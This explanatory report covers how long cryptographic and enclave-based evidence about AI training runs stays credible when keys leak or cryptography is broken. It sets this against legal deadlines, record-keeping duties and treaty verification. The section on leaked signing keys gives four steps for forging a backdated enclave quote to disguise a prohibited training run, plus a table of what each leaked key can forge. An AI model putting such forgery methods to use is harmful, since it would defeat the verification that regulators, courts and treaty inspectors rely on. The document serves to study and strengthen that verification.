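# How long evidence about AI training stays trustworthy when enclave keys leak or cryptography is broken

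## What does a training attestation prove, and what does it rest on?

A training attestation is a signed or mathematically proved statement that a given AI model came from a given training run. Developers usually keep their training data and their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret, so a regulator or customer normally has only the developer's word for how they built a model. An attestation gives the outsider something to check. In one kind, the developer trains the model inside an enclave, a part of a processor or a virtual machine that the chip isolates from the rest of the computer, and the chip signs a record of what ran. The other kind is a proof of training, a file of numbers that anyone can check without repeating the training or seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes both technologies as "trusted computers"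 because both offer assurance that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input.

Suppose a developer claims that model M came from running code C on dataset D, with no more than a stated amount of computing. A court might care about D in a dispute over stolen records, while an inspector might care about the amount of computing under an agreement that caps the size of training runs. Either kind of attestation can support the claim, but on different grounds, and those grounds can fail long after the developer has filed the evidence.

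### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated string. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, but with a good hash function nobody can find two that do. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, proving that such collisions exist is trivial and does not show that anyone knows one.

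The holder of a secret key can put a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Under the usual standard of security, an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot feasibly compute a valid signature on a new one. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the secret key signed those exact bytes, but it doesn't show when they did so.

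A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. Balan and colleagues say it must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning nobody can later open it to different data. A developer can publish a commitment to its training set today, keep the set private, and open the commitment to a regulator years later.

All of these tools depend on some computation being too hard to carry out. Most of these computations are possible in principle, and people judge them too hard based on the computers and mathematics of their time.

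### The enclave route

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's public key. A certificate is a signed message, so a reader can follow a chain of signatures from the chip to the manufacturer's own key.

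The chip signs a message about an enclave, called a quote, using a key called the attestation key. Guttman and Ramsdell, in *Understanding Attestation*, define a quote as an assertion that an enclave is under the control of particular code, and it may also tie other data to that enclave. In a training attestation, most of the claim is in that other data. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a working version for language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.

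1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software, including the training code C, as it launches the machine.
2. Whoever wants the attestation sends a request that names the operation (here, training), the inputs and a challenge value.
3. The virtual machine hashes the dataset D, the model architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units) and the training settings as it loads them.
4. It trains the model, hashes the finished weights M, and obtains a signed token from the graphics chip about that chip's own configuration.
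5. It hands the hashes and the challenge to the processor, which binds them to the hash of the software with a keyed checksum.
6. A special Intel enclave verifies the checksum and signs the whole record with the attestation key. The result is the quote.

AMD's design has a simpler final step, in which a dedicated security processor signs the report directly (Christer and Rezabek, *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*).

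Hashing D takes some care. Training sets are often too large for the enclave's memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, in random order, and a dishonest developer controls that disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record dᵢ together with its position i at the moment of reading, and multiply the results:

H(D) = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · … · h(dₙ, n) mod q

where q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random sampling does no harm, while a swapped or altered record changes H(D).

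The verifier then checks the signature, followed by the challenge. Next she compares the software and hardware measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and finally she checks the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The design doesn't measure computing directly, so she has to work out the amount from the architecture, the size of the dataset and settings such as the number of passes over the data. Her answer covers only this run and leaves out any computing the developer used elsewhere to train the starting weights. However, the quote for a fine-tuning run includes a hash of the starting model, so she can demand a quote for every earlier stage and link them into a chain.

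Chantasantitam and colleagues tested attestation by training GPT-2, a model of 124 million parameters, which took about 400 minutes. Attestation added 0.014% to that time when the dataset sat in protected memory and 5.6% when it stayed on disk. This overhead is modest, but the model is small. Large developers spread a training run over thousands of chips, and the team leaves proofs of distributed training to future work.

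A quote also does not show what C can do. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it, attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". For example, Trask and colleagues note that if the attested software includes a remote-login service, an administrator could log in and change the code after the signed hash has been sent. Their remedy is to build the software from public source so that any third party can rebuild it and get the same hash. Without that, a verifier learns that some fixed program ran, but not which one. The lowest layers, the processor's own microcode and firmware, remain closed, so she has to trust the manufacturer for those.

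Everything above depends on the keys. According to Trask and colleagues, the root of trust is broken if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates. Guttman and Ramsdell divide the assumption into two parts: only the intended holder has the key, and the holder uses it only as the protocol prescribes. They concede that published attacks on Intel's chips had already shown this assumption to be false for the system they modeled.

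This assumption is harder to satisfy for training than for most uses of enclaves, because the likely cheat is the developer itself. The usual customer rents a machine and worries about the cloud company, which would have to collude with the chipmaker to deceive her. A developer attesting to its own training run has a motive to lie, may own the machine, and can keep the hardware in its own building for years. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume a cheat who controls all the software outside the enclave, but they exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

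### The proof route

A proof of training removes the chipmaker. The developer publishes commitments to D and to the weights, and the training procedure C is public. Training is a long series of small steps: take a batch of data, compute the model's predictions, measure the errors, work out in which direction to adjust each weight (the gradient g), and adjust. In the simplest case

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·gₜ

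where η sets the size of the adjustment. For every step the developer proves that wₜ₊₁ follows from wₜ and the committed data. The last set of weights is M.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) does this for linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models. At the largest setting tested, with 256 records per batch and 23 features per record, each step needs a proof of about 80 kilobytes, which takes about three seconds to make and half a second to check.

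A short proof can cover a long calculation because the prover rewrites the calculation as statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a randomly chosen point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the number system in use, about 2²⁵⁵ in Sharma's protocol. A cheating prover has the wrong polynomial, so a check at one random point almost certainly exposes it, provided the prover could not predict the point. In a live exchange, the verifier picks the point. For a stored proof, the prover computes it by hashing everything sent so far, so the proof also depends on the hash function.

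Such a proof must satisfy three conditions. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier. Soundness means nobody can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. *ZKBoost* (2026) states a stronger form for training, in which anyone who outputs a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm produces from it. Zero-knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the data or weights except that the statement is true.

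For evidence that has to last, the exact definition of soundness matters most. Balan and colleagues explain that a proof, in the strict sense, is sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, while an "argument" is sound only against a cheater with limited computing power, although they use "zero-knowledge proof" for both. Most of the compact systems used in practice are arguments. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines soundness to mean that every efficient cheating prover succeeds with only negligible probability. What counts as efficient may change by 2037, so this guarantee may not last.

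The proof route therefore rests on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Some systems, including Sharma's protocol, also need a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that creates public parameters and a secret trapdoor. The procedure must destroy the trapdoor, because anyone who held it could prove false statements. The protocol itself must also be correct. Sharma found and repaired a gap in the verifier for linear regression, which had not checked the error values against the labels in the data. A second gap remains open. The protocol commits to the data twice, by column for the training proof and by record for tracing ownership, but nothing yet ensures that the two commitments contain the same data.

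A proof of training is better evidence of the amount of computing than an enclave attestation, because the verifier can count the proved steps. As with the enclave, the statement must specify where the initial weights came from. Both also leave open whether the dataset contains somebody else's records. Sharma points out that an ordinary proof of training shows that the weights follow from the committed dataset but doesn't restrict whose records are in it.

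For now, proving a full training run is impractical for large models. Liang and colleagues say it would take too much computation for language models, and instead prove that a committed set of weights reaches a certain score on text that an auditor chooses. That can be useful to an auditor, but it doesn't establish C, D or the amount of computing, and it would not support the claim about M, even though the last three letters of the system's name stand for "proof of training".

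*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes for bank supervision. Enclaves run at close to normal speed but require trust in a hardware vendor, while proofs are slow but don't require that trust. The paper treats the choice as a matter of policy. A supervisor who acts on evidence within weeks can reasonably put speed first. Both routes share a further problem when the evidence must still convince someone a decade later.

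### Checking on the day and checking years later

A verifier who is present when a quote is generated can confirm that it is new in a way no later reader can. She picks a random number, called a nonce, and requires the quote to contain it. Since nobody knew the number before she sent it, the quote cannot be an old one being replayed.

Training attestations rarely work like this, because most of their eventual readers are not present when the attestation is made. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead of a nonce. That is sensible while the attestation key stays secret. Once the key is exposed, anyone who has it can sign a quote containing any date, so a quote dated 2026 is no evidence that it existed in 2026.

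Proofs can similarly lose information about the order of events. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor chooses the test text only after the developer has committed to the weights, which prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. The auditor knows the order because they took part. Someone who reads the transcript later sees a commitment and a test, but needs other evidence of which came first.

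To check an attestation, the later reader also needs data or services from the companies involved. In the version of Intel's system that Guttman and Ramsdell modeled, a client needed an Intel server to verify a quote. Newer designs let the reader check the signature directly, but she still needs the certificates, the reference measurements and the source code of C, and the companies that publish them may no longer provide them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the freshness of the reference values among the factors that determine how strong such evidence is. A proof of training is easier to store, because the reader can check it without a company's help if she has the commitments, the public parameters and a program that runs the check.

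With a complete archive, the check gives the same result in 2037 as in 2026 because the bytes have not changed. By 2037, however, more people may be able to produce those bytes.

### Three dates

How much a later reader can trust the evidence depends on three dates. The first is when the developer made the evidence. The second is the break date, the earliest date on which anyone could forge that kind of evidence, whether through a leaked key, a surviving trapdoor or new mathematics. The third is the disclosure date, when the public learned that forgery was possible.

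| Year | Event | What a valid attestation shows to someone who checks it then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A developer attests to the training of model M | The claim is true, if the keys or the mathematics hold |
| 2031 | Break date: somebody gains the ability to forge | The reader still thinks the claim is true, but a forgery would also pass |
| 2033 | Disclosure date: the public finds out | The file is either genuine or a forgery |
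| 2037 | A court examines the file | The same, unless other evidence shows that the file existed before 2031 |

An inspector who checked the file in 2028 had good reason to accept it, and the events of 2031 do not change how the developer trained the model. An inspector who first saw the file in 2032 did not have the same reason to accept it, and had no way of knowing that. The court in 2037 knows more than either inspector but can conclude less from the file alone, because a genuine attestation from 2026 and a forgery from 2032 pass the same test.

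The court can still rely on the 2026 attestation, even though forging a new one has become easy, if it can establish that the file existed before the break date. This requires a trusted timestamp rather than the date inside the file. A trusted timestamp is evidence from a third party or a public log that the data existed by a certain day, and it only helps if the same break did not make it forgeable too.

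The court may not know the break date. A disclosure in 2033 shows that forgery was possible by then, but whoever first stole a key has little reason to say when. A careful court would have to use the earliest plausible date. If the timestamp shows only that the file existed in 2030, and experts think the key could have leaked in 2029, the timestamp does not rule out forgery. The break date can even fall before the evidence was made. If somebody kept the trapdoor from a setup in 2024, they could have forged proofs from the first day, and even a perfect timestamp from 2026 would show only that the file existed by then, not that it was genuine.

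## How long must evidence about training stay trustworthy?

A training attestation must remain credible to a court or an inspector until all disputes in which it matters are over and no new ones can be started. This period is its evidence term. Lawyers have to work it out from rules written for other purposes: deadlines for lawsuits, duties to keep records, and the length of international agreements. Depending on the rule, the term ranges from about five years to no fixed end.

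### Injury claims in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice, Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Claims can cover death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data, but companies can't claim for their own losses.

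The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date set by a corrigendum in May 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive. Which directive covers an AI model therefore depends on when the model was released, not when it was trained.

Two time limits then run at once. Under Article 16, an injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Under Article 17, her right to compensation expires ten years after the product first came on the market, whatever she knew, unless she has already sued the liable company. National law may pause the three-year limit, but Article 17 doesn't provide for pausing the ten-year one.

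The ten years become 25 if she could not sue in time because the injury was latent. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, describes these as cases where medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in October 2026, files an attestation the same month, and in June 2027 starts selling the model as a tool that plans radiation treatment. In September 2034 the tool sets too high a dose for two patients. One develops burns within days and learns the cause at once. Her three-year limit would run until September 2037, but the ten-year expiry falls in June 2037, so she must sue by then. The other patient feels well until 2049, when doctors find a tumor and trace it to the overdose. He can still sue in 2050 because the longer period runs until June 2052.

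If the developer had released the tool in October 2026, the 1985 directive would apply instead. Claims under that directive also expire after ten years, so the first patient would have had to sue by October 2036. It has no extension for latent injury, so the second patient would have been too late. If the tool had been released in the last weeks of December 2026, the second patient could still sue, but the first could not if she waited until 2037.

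The attestation has to stay trustworthy for longer than these deadlines. It was already eight months old when the tool went on sale, and the deadlines only set when a lawsuit must start. Judges read the evidence after that. If each case and its appeals take three years, which is only a guess, the attestation must still convince a court when it is almost 14 years old in the first patient's case and almost 29 years old in the second's.

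Retraining can extend the term further. When a company substantially modifies a product, the ten years start again for the modified version. A modification can count as substantial if, for example, it raises the level of risk and changes the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. If another company fine-tunes the 2026 model in this way and releases the result in 2033, people could sue over the new version until 2043. The fine-tuning company escapes liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part its changes did not affect. To prove that, it would want good evidence of what the original developer did in 2026.

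### Injury claims in the United States

American injury law is mostly state law, and each state sets its own limitation period. People generally have two years to sue for personal injury in California and three in New York.

When a limitation period starts matters more than how long it lasts. Under California's discovery rule, the period starts when the injured person learns, or has reason to suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused the harm. In New York, it usually starts at the injury. New York's legislature made an exception for the slow effects of exposure to harmful substances, but it is uncertain whether this would cover a radiation overdose planned by software.

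Some states add a statute of repose, which ends the right to sue a fixed time after the defendant's last act, such as the sale, even if nobody has been hurt yet. A limitation period instead starts when the claim arises, as the US Supreme Court explained in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014). Europe's ten-year expiry works like a statute of repose. Texas bars most product claims 15 years after the sale, with an exception for diseases that appear late. California and New York have no general statute of repose for products. Where such a statute exists, it protects a developer only if the court treats the model as a product, and American courts have not settled whether it is one.

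A Californian with a tumor like the second patient's could therefore sue in 2050, or in 2060 if the tumor appeared later. Children can also bring late claims, because California pauses the time limit for suing until they turn 18. A five-year-old harmed by a chatbot in 2034 would turn 18 in 2047 and could sue until 2049.

### Duties to keep records

Legal retention periods show how far ahead lawmakers were looking, though keeping a document doesn't ensure that it will still convince anyone. In Europe the usual period is ten years. Article 18 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after a system reaches the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists them all, including the technical documentation, the quality-management records and the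 declaration that the system conforms to EU law. The minimum for logs of the system in operation is only six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*.

An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The duty to keep documents now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The radiation tool would go on sale in June 2027, before either date. The Act's transitional rules generally exempt such earlier systems until their design changes significantly.

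Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to document each model and to keep superseded versions of that documentation until ten years after the model's release (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). They also keep records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years and some reports for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

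These periods match the ordinary time limit for product claims but are shorter than the extended one. A developer could comply with them all, delete its files in 2037, and have no evidence when the second patient sues in 2050. Even if it kept the files, its attestation could by then no longer prove anything.

American state laws on the largest models require records to be kept for less time. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to keep the full text for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, signed by the governor in March 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance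 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's first version was stricter. As the National Law Review summarized it, developers had to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The amendment dropped that retention period, but Illinois has since adopted it for audit reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must keep the full report of its yearly outside audit while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. Of the three states, only Illinois requires such audits, which start in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. If a model were deployed from 2028 to 2037, its developer would have to keep the reports until 2042.

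All these American duties apply to published documents and audit reports. They don't require a developer to keep the training data, the intermediate weights or an attestation.

However, the three laws share a definition that could make old attestations useful for much longer. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and adds 0.1 × 10²⁶ in 2033. The total is under the threshold only if the 2026 figure is right. An official who doubts the total in 2033 has to check a seven-year-old claim, and the same question comes up each time the developer builds on those weights.

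### Agreements between states

An inspector's deadline depends on the agreement she works under. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. The two governments extended it by five years, the only extension the treaty allowed, and it ended in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no end date. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear material under safeguards agreements that last as long as a state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995.

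Verifying a long treaty doesn't always require old records. Under New START, the two sides exchanged fresh data every six months, and inspectors compared it with the missiles and warheads they inspected. A false count from 2012 mattered little by 2020 if the 2020 count was right.

Other agreements depend heavily on evidence about the past. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare every plant that has produced chemical weapons since 1946. Syria joined in 2013, and more than ten years later inspectors were still trying to resolve gaps in its original declaration. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, but decay products in the agency's samples, which show roughly when plutonium was separated, pointed to several occasions. The standard safeguards agreement requires operators to keep their records for only five years, but inspectors could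 also check the history from the material itself.

Model weights offer no comparable check. A file doesn't decay, so nobody can tell its age by measuring it. An inspector who wants to know when and how a state trained a model depends much more on declarations made at the time.

An agreement signed in 2028 might cap new training runs but let states keep the models they already have. Suppose that in 2036 inspectors find a powerful model in a government data center, and the government produces a quote dated 2026 to show that the model predates the cap. If the attestation key leaked in 2031, the quote could be real, or the government could have signed it last week to disguise an illegal run. An honest government would lose its best defense, because inspectors couldn't tell its real quote from a forged one. Old declarations therefore have to stay checkable for as long as the agreement runs. The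 same is true if the agreement caps cumulative computing, since every later total includes the early runs, or if an informer comes forward in 2036 with claims about 2029.

The best-known proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on detailed records. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which started much of this work, proposes that AI chips save fingerprints of the weights at intervals during training. The developer would keep a transcript of the run with the data, the settings and the intermediate weights. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask for a transcript that accounts for each one, and repeat parts of the training to see whether the results match.

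The developer must therefore keep the transcript until the last inspection that might require it, which may be expensive. Each saved copy of a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so a thousand copies take up two petabytes. The fingerprints take up almost no space, but the hash function behind them must stay secure for just as long. If someone learned to construct a false transcript with the same fingerprints, even the full archive could no longer show which transcript was genuine.

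*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The overlap is mainly meant to force a cheat to defeat several checks at once, but it would also help with old evidence. A chip key leaked in 2031 would not compromise what a separate device recorded in 2026, provided the device signed its records with a different key.

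No one knows how long such an agreement would last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training that would stay in place until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. That condition has no date, so anyone designing the evidence should plan for it to stay trustworthy for decades.

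The table applies these rules to the model the developer trained in October 2026 and released in June 2027. It assumes that each court case takes three years and that the model also falls under the code of practice and the state laws.

| Who may need the 2026 attestation | Latest date | Age of the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| State official in California or New York checking text withheld from a 2027 document | 2032 | About 6 years |
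| EU official checking documentation under the code of practice | June 2037 | Almost 11 years |
| European court, ordinary injury | Suit by June 2037, judgment in 2040 | Almost 14 years |
| Illinois official checking an audit of a model withdrawn in 2037 | 2042 | About 16 years |
| European court, latent injury | Suit by June 2052, judgment in 2055 | Almost 29 years |
| California court, injury discovered late | No fixed date | No limit |
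| Inspector under an agreement without an end date | No fixed date | No limit |

### Comparing the term with the break date

Cryptographers already have a rule for this kind of planning. Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo devised it for encryption that a future quantum computer could break. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until such a computer exists. There is a problem if

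x + y > z

The y is included because people keep using the old system until its replacement is ready. They will encrypt the last file with it y years from now, and that file must then stay secret for x more years.

Mosca's inequality carries over to evidence. Write t for the year in which a developer makes an attestation, L for its evidence term and B for the break date, when forgery first becomes possible. Unless somebody renews it, the attestation is safe only if

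t + L < B

For the first patient's case, t + L is 2026 + 14 = 2040, and for the second's it is 2026 + 29 = 2055. With a break date of 2031, as in the earlier leaked-key example, the attestation fails both tests. If the developer keeps using the same scheme for three more years, its last attestation will date from 2029, and the scheme will have to hold until 2043 for the first case or 2058 for the second.

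An attestation needs protection for its whole term, much as a secret does, because the reader who matters may see it for the first time in 2040. People who plan the replacement of old cryptography often treat signatures as less urgent than encryption. They reason that an eavesdropper can record a secret message today and read it in 2040, whereas a signature forged in 2040 can't deceive somebody who checked the real one in 2027. That reasoning works for a software update, which a computer checks once and installs, but not for evidence that may first be checked years later.

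A developer may be able to keep evidence trustworthy by adding a trusted timestamp under stronger cryptography before the original cryptography is broken. Secrets can't be protected this way once an eavesdropper has copied the encrypted message. An attestation that fails the inequality is therefore not yet worthless, but it needs to be renewed before the break.

Nobody knows B in advance, so a planner has to work with probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a scheme has a 3% chance of failing in any year in which it has not failed already. Its chance of surviving n years is

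S(n) = 0.97ⁿ

which gives S(10) = 0.74 and S(25) = 0.47. A scheme that would probably last through the ordinary European expiry period is thus slightly more likely than not to fail before the period for latent injury ends. Over the 29 years of the second patient's case the chance of survival falls to 0.41. To have a 90% chance of lasting 25 years, the scheme would need a yearly failure rate of about 0.4%.

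An attestation usually depends on several things. If the signature scheme and the secrecy of the attestation key each have an independent 3% chance of failing per year, the probability that both survive is 0.54 over ten years and 0.22 over 25 years.

The 3% yearly risk is invented, and the real risk probably isn't constant. Progress toward quantum computers would make later years more dangerous than earlier ones. A scheme with a yearly risk of 1% for ten years and 4.3% afterward has the same 0.47 chance of lasting 25 years as one with a constant 3% risk, but its chance of lasting ten years is 0.90 rather than 0.74. Someone who cares only about ordinary product claims would judge the two schemes very differently. A trusted setup instead carries much of its risk on the first day, because somebody may have kept the trapdoor. If the participants destroyed it, that particular risk does not grow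 over time.

The formula also treats each attestation separately. If a hundred developers use the same signature scheme, a mathematical break would undermine all their evidence at once, so a survival chance of 0.47 over 25 years doesn't mean that about 47 of them will still have good evidence. A court or treaty body could then doubt every old declaration that relied on the scheme. A leaked key might affect only one chip or one manufacturer's products.

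A constant rate also doesn't account for motive. Few people would spend millions of dollars to extract a key from an old chip for its own sake, but more might if a forged quote from 2026 could defeat a large damages claim or make an illegal model look legal. The risk to an attestation may therefore rise with the importance of the dispute.

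## What happens to past enclave attestations when a signing key leaks?

Anyone who obtains an attestation key can backdate new quotes, because a quote contains no date that a reader can trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's enclave system, lists the fields in AMD's quotes. They include a hash of the software that the machine started, the chip's firmware versions, some platform settings, a chip identifier, and 64 bytes that the software inside the enclave can fill with anything, but there is no date field. Intel's quotes have similar contents, also with 64 free bytes and no date.

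The free bytes normally hold a hash of whatever data the developer wants to attach. The attached data can include a nonce or a date, but the chip doesn't check the date before signing.

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2033, in breach of an agreement, and wants to pass it off as a model from 2026. If it has a leaked key from a machine of that age, it doesn't need an enclave:

1. It takes the hash of a training program that was public in 2026.
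2. It hashes the new weights, a suitable dataset and a date in 2026, and puts the result in the free bytes.
3. It fills in the firmware versions that were current in 2026.
4. It signs the record with the leaked key and attaches the certificates that the chipmaker issued for that key.

A reader who runs the usual checks in 2037 could accept a backdated forgery. How far back a forger can date a quote is limited, because a chip first sold in 2030 can't have signed anything in 2026, certificates have start dates, and newer firmware writes reports in newer formats. Readers can use these limits to catch a careless forger, but not to show that a genuine quote is as old as the developer says.

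### What each key can forge

The attestation key is the last in a chain of certified keys that starts with the chip's manufacturer. On an Intel server, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes, an enclave supplied by Intel generates the attestation key. Another Intel enclave certifies it with a key specific to that machine, and Intel certifies the machine's key. An AMD chip derives its attestation key from its firmware versions and a secret seed in the silicon, and AMD certifies the attestation key.

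| Key that leaks | What its holder can sign |
|---|---|
| Attestation key of one machine | Quotes that appear to come from that machine (on AMD, for one set of firmware versions) |
| Intel certifying key of one machine | Certificates for new attestation keys, and so any quote from that machine |
| AMD root seed of one chip | Reports from that chip for every firmware version |
| The chipmaker's own root key | Certificates for any machine, including machines that never existed |

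AMD keeps its root key in tamper-resistant hardware and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. None of the attacks described below obtained a chipmaker's root key.

AMD ties its attestation keys to firmware versions to limit the damage from a leak, but the design does little for old evidence. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how it works. The chip starts from the root seed and hashes it again and again:

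sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ)

The newer the firmware, the nearer its seed is to the start of the hash chain. Since nobody can run a hash backward, someone who breaks into old firmware can't work out the seed for a newer version. Anyone with a newer seed, however, can compute all the older ones. AMD designed it this way so that a machine can still attest correctly after a return to older firmware. As a result, a seed stolen from a machine in 2031 can yield the key that the same machine signed with in 2026. A thief who gets only the signing key, and not the seed behind it, can't derive the earlier keys.

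### Registering machines in advance

If a developer claims only that it trained a model in some genuine enclave, a forger can use a key from any machine that whoever checks the evidence would trust, even a second-hand server that had nothing to do with the training. If the developer told a regulator in 2026 which machines it would use, the forger needs a key from one of those machines.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100,000 trusted machines in the world and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking its key to an outsider. Over ten years, the chance that at least one key leaks is

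1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

For a developer that registered 1,000 machines, the exponent is 10,000 and the chance is about 0.01. These figures are invented, and they don't cover a developer extracting a key from its own machine. Registration also helps against that if the claim requires a quote from every machine in the run, because the developer would then need 1,000 keys rather than one.

The register has to identify each machine in a way that a later reader can match to a quote. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at a company that uses enclaves, every quote from Intel's current system contains an identifier for the processor. AMD's reports normally do too, but AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key whose certificate leaves out the chip's identity. A developer that rents AMD machines should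 therefore ask for the ordinary key. Registering each machine's public key along with its identifier is safer, because someone with the chipmaker's root key could otherwise certify a different key under the same identifier. The register also needs a trusted timestamp, or the developer could add machines to it later.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues recommend a similar list in *TEE.fail* as a defense for today's users, who would accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. Intel has published a scheme in which a data center's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine, although according to the engineer's post, the tools are not yet available. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes endorsements by organizations. For a training attestation, the signer should be somebody other than the developer, such as a cloud company or an inspectorate.

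In Intel's scheme, if the operator resets a machine after a leak, the machine gets a new identifier and the old endorsement lapses. This helps current users, because forged quotes under the old identifier then fail verification. But genuine quotes from before the reset also fail, unless later users have kept the old endorsement and can show when it was valid.

### Why revocation does not settle the past

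When a chipmaker learns of a leak, it can revoke the key's certificate by adding the certificate's serial number to a signed list. Verifiers reject any quote that depends on a listed certificate. This protects people who check new quotes against a current list, but it doesn't help them tell honest old quotes from forgeries, because the list identifies certificates and not individual quotes. An honest quote from 2026 and a forgery from 2032 can depend on the same certificate. A reader who uses the current list has to reject both, while a reader who uses a list from 2026, on which the certificate doesn't appear, accepts both.

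Checking a quote as of 2026 makes sense only if a trusted timestamp shows that the quote existed then. For an Intel quote, the verifier also needs the certificates, the revocation lists, and Intel's signed statements of which firmware versions it considered up to date. Intel's verification software lets her choose the date it uses to check whether these files have expired, but she has to supply files from that date. The lists and statements expire quickly, and she can't count on finding old copies in 2037. The developer should therefore archive all these files with the quote and timestamp everything together.

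A current revocation list may omit older revocations. Under RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates and revocation lists, an issuer can drop an entry once it has appeared on one regular list issued after the revoked certificate expired. If a chipmaker revoked a certificate in 2033 because its key had leaked, and the certificate expired in 2035, a list from 2037 might not mention it. A reader who saw only that list could assume the certificate had expired without its key ever being compromised.

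The same standard addresses the timing problem by letting an entry include an invalidity date as well as a revocation date. The invalidity date is the day on which the issuer knows or suspects the key leaked, and it can be earlier than the revocation date. For example, a chipmaker could revoke a certificate in 2033 and give 2031 as the invalidity date. A court could then accept a quote timestamped in 2029.

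The invalidity date field is the closest thing in the system to an official break date, but it is optional, and verification software may ignore it. Its accuracy depends on what the chipmaker knows. A chipmaker that hears about a leak from researchers can ask them when they extracted the key, but it can't know whether someone else did so earlier. The date also helps only if the quote has a trusted timestamp.

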